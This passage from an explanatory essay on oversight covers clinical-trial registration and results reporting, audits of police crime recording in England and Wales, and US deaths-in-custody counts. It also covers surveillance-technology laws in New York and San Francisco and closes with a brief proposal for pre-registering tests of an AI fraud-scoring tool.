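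The regulator had the trial data in this case, but other overseers did not. McGoey found that many policymakers in Britain's National Health Service were frustrated because they could not get the data they needed to write treatment guidelines.

### Announcing the trial before the result

The repair starts with a public register, where whoever runs a trial enters it before it begins so that outsiders know to expect a result. The American register, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, but companies were slow to use it. In 2004 the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials registered in advance, and the rate of registration rose by 73% in five months the following year. The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 made registration compulsory for most drug and device trials after the earliest phase.

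The entry also names a main outcome, such as the change in a depression score after eight weeks. Suppose a useless drug has a 5% chance of looking effective on any one measure. If researchers track ten unrelated measures and report whichever looks best, the chance that the drug looks effective on at least one is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If they have to name one measure in advance, the chance stays at 5%. But researchers can edit the entry later. *Funding source and primary outcome changes in clinical trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that many did so after the trial had started, and that the changes were associated with statistically significant results.

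American rules require trial results within a year of the last measurement of the main outcome, though companies can delay if the product is not yet approved. The duty took full effect only for trials with results due after January 2018, according to the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*. Penalties for missing the deadline can reach $10,000 a day.

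The European Union's Clinical Trials Regulation, which has applied since January 2022, makes registration part of getting permission to run a trial. A company applies through the same system that later publishes the trial, so nobody can lawfully start an unregistered one. The company must normally submit a summary of results, along with a plain-language version, within a year of the trial's end. National governments set the penalties for breaking these rules.

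### Did registration change the results?

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, an American government funder. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 (8%) from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had been registered before publication.

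Kaplan and Irvin checked other explanations. The later trials compared drugs with placebos about as often as earlier ones. Companies helped to fund or supply nearly all the later trials, which should have produced more good results. Most suggestively, 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some measure other than the main one. If the researchers had been free to choose their main measure afterwards, about half of the trials might still have looked successful.

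But Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that their design can't show that registration caused the drop. Registration and the date of publication changed together, so their effects can't be separated. Ordinary care for heart patients was also improving, which made it harder for a new treatment to add any benefit. And 18 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before 2000, when the register did not yet exist, so many must have registered partway through. Registering late could still have stopped researchers from choosing an outcome after seeing the results, but it is a weaker safeguard than registering at the start.

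*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the 2008 antidepressant study with four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. The effect sizes below measure the difference between drug and placebo in standard deviations. The 2022 paper counts one more of the older trials as negative than the 2008 paper did.

| | Older drugs | Newer drugs |
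|---|---|---|
| Drugs and trials | 12 drugs, 74 trials | 4 drugs, 30 trials |
| Negative trials that journals reported openly | 4 of 37 (11%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Effect size in FDA files | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Effect size in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

Reporting had improved, but doctors still could not read an honest account of eight failed trials, about half of all the failures. Six had not been published. The other two had appeared only in a combined analysis that used a different statistical method and came out positive.

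The list of trials in the 2022 paper provides evidence for registration that the published comparison of old and new drugs does not. The list gives a register number for eight of the 15 negative trials, and journals reported six of those openly. Journals reported only one of the seven without a number, and those seven include all six unpublished trials. But five of the six unpublished trials tested the same drug, vilazodone, so a single company's habits could account for most of the difference. Companies that register their trials might also have published them anyway. Turner and colleagues think the new rules played a major part in the improvement, but accept that lawsuits and bad publicity might have produced much of it without them.

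### Rosiglitazone

A causal claim is easier to support for rosiglitazone, GSK's diabetes drug. New York's attorney general had sued the company in 2004 for hiding the results of its paroxetine trials in children. GSK settled by agreeing to post online summaries of the studies of all its products.

In 2007 the cardiologist Steven Nissen and the statistician Kathy Wolski used that register to combine 42 trials of rosiglitazone, most of them unpublished. They counted 86 heart attacks among patients on the drug and 72 in the comparison groups, which were smaller, and estimated that the drug raised the odds of a heart attack by 43%. No single trial had been large enough to reveal this. Outsiders could not have done this analysis without the register, which came out of the settlement.

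Publication let outsiders find a warning sign, but that does not show the warning was right. The result was barely statistically significant. The FDA restricted the drug in 2010 and lifted most of the restrictions in 2013, after experts had re-examined a large trial. The FDA already knew of the possible risk before 2007, because GSK had sent it a similar pooled analysis in 2006. Patients and their doctors, whom nobody had told about that analysis, gained most from the register.

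### Deadlines without fines

On 30 March 2026 the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials that seemed to lack required results (Foley & Lardner, *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement*, 2026). The agency's analysis found no results for 29.6% of the studies very likely required to report them (Citeline, *FDA Nudges Sponsors To Disclose Clinical Trial Results*, 2026). In Europe, Pkhakadze's *Key Finding* (2026) reports that only 48% of results appeared within the legal time limit and that the European Medicines Agency is introducing new enforcement measures. The two figures are not comparable because the American one counts late results as reported.

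To enforce trial-reporting rules, the FDA first sends a private warning, called a pre-notice, then a formal notice, and can fine a recipient that does not correct the problem within 30 days. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* counted 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021. As of July 2026, the agency's own list, *ClinicalTrials.gov*, showed no fine against any of the eight. In October the FDA sent letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

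A company that is a year late could owe $3.65m, but there have been only eight notices for a backlog of 3,000 trials, fewer than one in 300, and the expected fine has been about zero. Turner and colleagues estimated that the government could have collected more than $5bn in fines by 2022. The FDA refused a petition to start imposing the fines, citing its discretion, but agreed to make the pre-notices public (Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*).

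Notices may work well enough without fines. The agency's list shows a response letter for each of the six notices it sent between 2021 and 2024, always within about ten months. This record supports sending hundreds of notices rather than eight.

About 70% of the American trials have results, which is surprisingly high given that far fewer employers publish audits under New York's weakly enforced hiring law. Several things could explain the difference, including pressure from journals and research funders. It may also help that the FDA has a list of trials and can see which results are missing, whereas New York has no list of the employers that owe an audit.

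A register does not help when a trial is known but its data are false, as with Study 3014, a trial of Ketek. That case required inspectors, and managers willing to pass on what the inspectors found. FDA staff told the Senate committee that they had learned to delay advisers' meetings until they had settled doubts about the data. But Slate (2015) describes a later case, the RECORD 4 trial, in which the agency told its advisers about problems at two sites although it knew of problems at others.

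### What would an AI company register?

The nearest equivalent for AI would be a test that somebody registers before running it. For the hypothetical benefits agency's fraud tool, the entry could give the software version, the threshold of 80, and a 60-day deadline for reporting the figures. It could name the main result as the share of honest claimants flagged, reported separately for people who had moved home and people who had not. If no figures appeared, the ministry would know they were missing even if it knew nothing else about the tool. The supplier also could not try ten measures of fairness and report the most flattering one.

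Such a register would be easier to cheat than one for drug trials. A drug trial takes months and needs hospitals and patients, and Turner and colleagues point out that the FDA receives the plan before the trial begins. A software engineer can run fifty private tests in an afternoon, then register the one the tool passed. The overseer could prevent this by providing new test cases after the supplier registers the test.

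AI systems also change after approval. A paroxetine tablet sold today contains the same drug that GSK tested in the 1990s, but a routine update can turn the fraud tool into a different product. A one-year deadline would help little if the company replaces the model after six months. Each entry would have to apply to one version, with rules for which changes require a new test. The FDA already does something like this for medical devices that contain AI. It can approve certain future changes in advance, together with the method for testing them.

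The licence is the hardest part of drug regulation to reproduce for AI systems. When the FDA approves a drug, it can require further studies, and companies completed these for nearly nine out of ten of the drugs concerned, according to RAPS's *Study*. That is better than the record for trial results in general, perhaps because a company with a product to sell doesn't want to fall out with the agency that approved it. A supplier of fraud-scoring software usually has no such approval to protect.

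But registrations rose steeply in 2005, before the law required registration for most trials. The rise was prompted by journal editors, who could not license or fine anyone but could refuse to publish unregistered trials. Governments have similar leverage as buyers of AI. A welfare ministry could refuse to buy any scoring tool unless the supplier had registered its tests beforehand and published all the results, including the bad ones.

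## Have blind spots in policing been repaired?

A drug regulator with a register of trials can see which results are late. Missing police records are harder to find, because a crime that nobody writes down doesn't show up as missing from any list. In England and Wales, inspectors listened to the public's calls and checked whether a crime record followed, and recording improved a great deal over the next decade. The US government relied on states to report deaths in custody and missed many of them. New York City made its police describe their surveillance technology, but for years let them decide how much of it to cover in a single description.

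### One crime in five

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) publishes the number of crimes that police in England and Wales record. It also publishes a survey that asks households about crimes they have experienced, whether or not they told the police. By 2013 the two measures had been diverging for a decade, and officers had told MPs that some forces routinely manipulated their figures, according to Full Fact's *Police crime figures not good enough for National Statistics quality mark* (2014).

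In January 2014 the UK Statistics Authority removed the National Statistics designation, a quality mark, from the police figures, though they remained official statistics. One of its reasons, quoted in Police Professional's *UKSA Downgrades Police Crime Statistics*, was that the ONS did not have enough information about the quality of the data. The Authority's chair, Andrew Dilnot, told the Public Administration Select Committee that the lack of regular audits since 2007–08 had been a concern for years. So the ONS had been publishing totals without knowing how inaccurate they were.

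The police inspectorate, then called HMIC, set out to measure the error in *Crime-recording* (2014). Each force supplied its log of incidents for the year to October 2013, which ended before HMIC announced the inspection, so no force could have improved its recording in anticipation. HMIC drew incidents at random, using the label the call handler first gave each one, because the final label would have hidden a burglary wrongly closed as a "suspicious incident". Auditors then examined the records, listened to calls, decided whether the national rules required a crime record, and checked whether there was one. Forces could dispute a decision, but HMIC made the final one.

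Police had failed to record 19% of the crimes reported to them, or more than 800,000 a year. The figure was 33% for violence and 26% for sexual offences. Forces had also cancelled some recorded crimes. HMIC reviewed 3,246 of these cancellations and found that 664 were wrong, including more than 200 for rape.

The inspectors looked for dishonesty and found little hard evidence of it. Officers and staff made many allegations in an online survey, but nobody came forward with proof. HMIC mainly blamed poor supervision and ignorance of the rules, though several forces accepted that the pursuit of targets had distorted recording in the past. Police had classified 96% of the recorded crimes correctly, which is evidence against a widespread practice of downgrading serious offences. The figure is weaker evidence against leaving crimes out deliberately, which would also have made the totals look better.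 Most of the problem was probably structural secrecy, and the targets gave managers little reason to correct it.

### How a sample finds what a list leaves out

Suppose a police force's list shows 8,000 crimes, all genuine. An auditor can't find unrecorded reports by checking the list, so she listens to 400 calls drawn at random from the telephone log. She decides that 250 described a crime, of which 200 are on the list. The list therefore holds about 80% of reported crimes, which means about 10,000 were reported (8,000 ÷ 0.8) and about 2,000 are missing.

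The sample had only 250 crimes, so the 80% figure could be off by about five percentage points either way, and the number missing is probably between 1,400 and 2,700. This estimate is imprecise, but anyone relying on the force's own list would have concluded that none were missing.

The method works because the telephone system logs a call before anyone decides whether it describes a crime, so it can't measure crimes reported in other ways. HMIC estimated that 92% of recorded crime came through control rooms or crime-recording centres, where it could draw a sample. Smaller checks suggested that recording was worse on other routes, such as station front desks and specialist units, so the true national recording rate may have been lower than 81%.

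A ministry could measure harm from the hypothetical benefits agency's fraud tool in a similar way. Suppose the agency's complaints log lists 30 people who lost a tenancy after a mistaken investigation. The ministry phones 200 people, chosen at random from the 4,000 whom the agency investigated and cleared, and ten say this happened to them. That suggests there were about 200 cases in all, of which the log recorded only 15%.

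### Twelve years of audits

The inspectorate, now called HMICFRS, repeated the exercise three times. Its *How effectively do the police record crime* gives, for each round, the estimated share of reported crime that police recorded.

| Round | All crime | Violent crime | Sexual offences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 80.5% | 66.9% | 74.2% |
| 2016–20 | 89.7% | 86.8% | 93.6% |
| 2021–22 | 92.9% | 90.0% | 96.2% |
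| 2023–25 | 94.8% | 93.6% | 95.9% |

Police recorded 5,309,536 crimes in the year to March 2025. HMICFRS estimates that 2.3% of these should not have been recorded, which leaves 5.187 million. If that is 94.8% of the crimes police should have recorded, the correct total is 5.472 million, and about 285,000 crimes are missing from the records.

The inspections probably caused much of the improvement. All nine forces consulted for the Office for Statistics Regulation's *The quality of police recorded crime statistics for England and Wales* (2024) called the inspections instrumental. Forces have a reason to flatter their inspector, but other evidence also suggests that inspection helped. Four forces that HMICFRS initially rated inadequate had all improved when it audited them again, and it reports that a small number of forces made progress only when it came back. West Yorkshire, where local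 targets had affected recording decisions in 2014, set up a well-staffed audit team and earned the top grade in 2018 and 2023.

Part of the latest rise in violent crime recording comes from a change in the rules. Since 2023, police who hear about stalking or harassment together with another offence by the same person usually record one crime instead of two. In *‘Distorted police statistics’ downplay domestic abuse reports, says Commissioner*, Jacques (2024) reports that Nicole Jacobs, the Domestic Abuse Commissioner, objected that the change "downplayed" the number of reports. An audit against the rules can't settle whether she is right, because a force can follow them perfectly while its totals show less of what victims went through.

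The audits also led police to record some crimes unnecessarily. Before the 2014 inspection, HMIC had found no such crimes in almost 3,000 incidents from eight forces. In 2021–25 it found 379 among 16,257 recorded crimes. People told the Office for Statistics Regulation that some forces had adopted the attitude "better record a crime in case HMICFRS fails us". Recording 2.3% of crimes unnecessarily is still much less serious than missing one in five.

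Recording remains very poor where police don't think of an incident as a crime. HMICFRS checked 2,242 incidents that forces had closed as antisocial behaviour aimed at a particular person or group. They contained 777 crimes, of which police had recorded 403. Half of the unrecorded crimes were harassment. In one case, a man with learning disabilities was afraid to leave his house because young people threw eggs at it. These incidents came from a separate sample, so the estimate of 285,000 may leave out many like them.

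The police crime figures have not regained their quality mark. In February 2015, *Police recorded crime statistics for England and Wales* (Pullinger, 2015) reported good progress on the Authority's 16 requirements for restoring it. But *Crime in England and Wales* (ONS, 2026) still labels only the household survey as accredited, and *Improving crime statistics for England and Wales* (ONS, 2026) describes an ongoing action plan for the police figures.

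A bigger worry is that HMICFRS has scaled back its audits. Its 2025–27 inspections concentrate on vulnerable victims and known weaknesses, and it may fully audit a force if it becomes concerned. This saves money, but HMICFRS used the random samples to learn which forces to be concerned about. The Office for Statistics Regulation had already warned that nobody knows how accurately forces record crime between inspections. The household survey is a weaker safeguard than it was, since its response rate fell from 64% before the pandemic to 48% in the year to March 2026, although the ONS finds little effect on its reliability.

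### Deaths that the US government did not count

For years the US federal government did not know how many people the police killed, although such killings are far rarer than burglaries in England and much harder to overlook. The Death in Custody Reporting Act of 2000 required states that received certain federal grants to report deaths in custody. In 2003 the Bureau of Justice Statistics, the Justice Department's statistical agency, added a programme for deaths during arrest, which relied on state coordinators, according to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *DOJ Implementation of DCRA of 2013*. The FBI separately collected reports of "justifiable homicides" from police forces that chose to send them.

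In a 2015 study for the Bureau of Justice Statistics, the research institute RTI International assessed the Bureau's and the FBI's counts of people killed by police. It estimated that police killed an average of 928 people a year in 2003–09 and 2011. The Bureau's programme recorded about 49% of these deaths and the FBI's count 46%, while 28% appeared in neither.

RTI had no complete list of deaths to check the FBI's and the Bureau's lists against, so it used the overlap between the two. If about half of the people on the FBI's list also appear on the Bureau's, the Bureau has probably recorded about half of all such deaths, including about half of those the FBI missed. If the lists are independent, the share of deaths missing from both is the product of the shares missing from each, 0.51 × 0.54, or about 28%. But the lists may not be independent. If some police departments report to neither,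 the overlap makes both lists seem more complete than they are, and the true number of deaths is higher than the estimate.

Newspapers did better by not waiting for the police to report. In 2015 the Guardian counted 1,146 people killed by police, and the Washington Post counted nearly 1,000 shot dead by officers on duty. Both relied heavily on local news. The Bureau of Justice Statistics then tried the same approach. Its news searches found 379 arrest-related deaths over three months in 2015, and asking police departments and coroners raised the total to 425. From this the bureau estimated about 1,900 such deaths a year, which also includes suicides and accidents.

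The government had a method that worked but didn't adopt it. A second reporting act, named for 2013 but signed in December 2014, covered deaths during arrest and in jails and prisons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Death in Custody Reporting Act*, the Justice Department issued three plans for collecting the data and did not start collecting it until the 2019 fiscal year. The department also moved the work from its statisticians to its grant-making agency, the Bureau of Justice Assistance, arguing that a statistical agency may not make policy. The final plan relied on reports from the states and dropped the news searches.

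In September 2022 auditors testified to a Senate subcommittee about the results. GAO's *Deaths in Custody* found that 70% of the states' records lacked at least one required element, such as a description of the death. The auditors also compared the records for fiscal year 2021 with public sources and found 990 deaths that states appeared not to have reported. Of these, 341 were on the states' own prison websites and 649 were in a public database of arrest-related deaths. In a bipartisan report, the subcommittee blamed the Justice Department for failing to implement the law.

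### A penalty that nobody could apply

Under the second Act, the attorney general may cut up to 10% of a non-compliant state's main federal grant for policing and justice. But by August 2022 the Justice Department had not determined whether any state had complied.

To do so, the Justice Department would have needed to know about deaths that a state left out. A state that reports 40 deaths sends the same form whether 40 people died or 60. The department had nothing like the FDA's register of trials to check the forms against, because it had given up the searches that could have produced a list of deaths.

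The penalty also falls on the wrong body. A sheriff who doesn't report a death in the county jail may lose nothing when the state loses part of its grant. *The Justice Department Must Improve Death in Custody Data*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, concedes this but argues that the threat could lead states to use their own power over local agencies. That might work if the threat were credible, but after years without a single finding of non-compliance, states had little reason to quarrel with their sheriffs.

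A duty to publish can also fail for administrative reasons. A 1994 law requires the Justice Department to publish a yearly summary of data on excessive force by police. GAO found that the department had not published one every year from 2016 to 2020, because officials had not given anyone the job.

The public still knows too little about deaths in custody and killings by police. The old federal series on deaths in prisons and jails stops at 2019. When the Congressional Research Service reviewed the second Act, the department had not released the state data that was meant to replace it. Law360's *DOJ Can't Justify Its Failure To Get Data On Deaths In Custody* describes the department's argument that the Act lets it use the data only for a report to Congress. The article calls that argument dubious because the department had published such data under the earlier law. The Washington Post stopped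 counting fatal police shootings at the end of 2024. Mapping Police Violence, a database run by campaigners, counted more than 1,300 killings by police that year. Private counts are weaker for jails and prisons, where a death may never make the news.

### Surveillance technology in New York and San Francisco

New York City's Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act of 2020 requires the police to publish a policy for each surveillance technology they use. The policy must cover what the technology can do, the rules for using it, how long the police keep the data and who else can get it. The police must publish a draft policy 90 days before using a new technology and take public comments, but they don't need anyone's permission to use it. The city's inspector general for the police checks compliance every year.

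The Act revealed a good deal. Wired reported in 2021 that the police had bought at least $159m of equipment and services since 2007 through a special fund that kept the contracts out of public view. But many of the first three dozen or so policies each covered a whole family of products. The inspector general concluded in 2022 that this grouping, together with vague standard wording, made it hard to tell which technologies the police had and what each one did. In 2023 the police added a robot dog and a patrol robot to their existing policy on "situational awareness cameras", which avoided the 90-day notice required for a new technology.

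This grouping is hard to classify as strategic or structural. It is sensible to write one policy for forty models of camera, and the police could argue that the same is true for a robot that carries cameras. But the grouping also let them avoid a public argument about robots.

The city council amended the rules in 2025. The police must now describe distinct technologies separately and name the outside bodies that can receive their data. They must also give the city's Department of Investigation, which houses the inspector general, an up-to-date, itemised list of their surveillance technology. A companion law requires regular audits of how the police use facial recognition. The inspector general can now compare the list with the published policies, but the police still write both. The inspector general would need another record, such as a random sample of purchase orders, to find technology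 missing from both.

San Francisco went further in 2019 by requiring its police to get a policy approved by the Board of Supervisors, the city's council, before acquiring or using a surveillance technology. The supervisors could then ask questions while they still had the power to refuse. In New York, the public can comment on a draft policy, but the police can go ahead regardless of the comments.

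The supervisors could approve a technology and still not know what happened afterwards. The same ordinance banned the city from using facial recognition, yet the Washington Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco's police had asked other forces to run at least five searches for them. As with the federal agents who borrowed other bodies' face-search systems, the rule covered the technology a force owned but not what it could borrow. The supervisors' power to refuse technology also drew opposition. In March 2024 the city's voters passed Proposition E, which lets police use a new technology for up to a year before bringing a policy to the supervisors.

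### Secrecy and paperwork

New York's police opposed the POST Act, arguing that describing their tools would help criminals and terrorists evade them. No operation is publicly known to have failed because of the policies published under the Act, but this is a weak test because the policies were so general. Britain provides a better test, since police there put up signs around live facial recognition cameras and the cameras still lead to arrests. Secrecy is easier to justify for the place and time of a covert operation than for the existence of a tool, and a confidential list for the inspector general addresses most of the remaining concerns. The argument about evasion does not apply to a count of people who have died in custody.

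The paperwork objection is also weakest for deaths. The United States has about 18,000 police agencies, and the Bureau of Justice Statistics estimates that there are about 1,900 arrest-related deaths a year, so the average agency would have to fill in a form about once every nine or ten years.

The concern about resources is stronger for ordinary crime. The Devon and Cornwall Police and Crime Commissioner's *How effectively do the police record crime* (2025) says that full compliance "can be resource intensive". The local force recorded 90.6% of reported crime, while the best force in the country recorded 98.1%. For every 100,000 reported crimes, closing that gap would take 7,500 more records a year, or about 20 a day. Police would also have a victim to contact and a case to consider for each record, which takes much more work than typing it. But that is the work the victim was asking for,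 and HMICFRS found that police were less likely to investigate properly when they had not recorded the crime.

Checking the records takes far less work than making them. The 2021–25 audits examined 19,414 reports across 43 forces, about 450 per force, which is enough to estimate a typical force's recording rate to within two or three percentage points.
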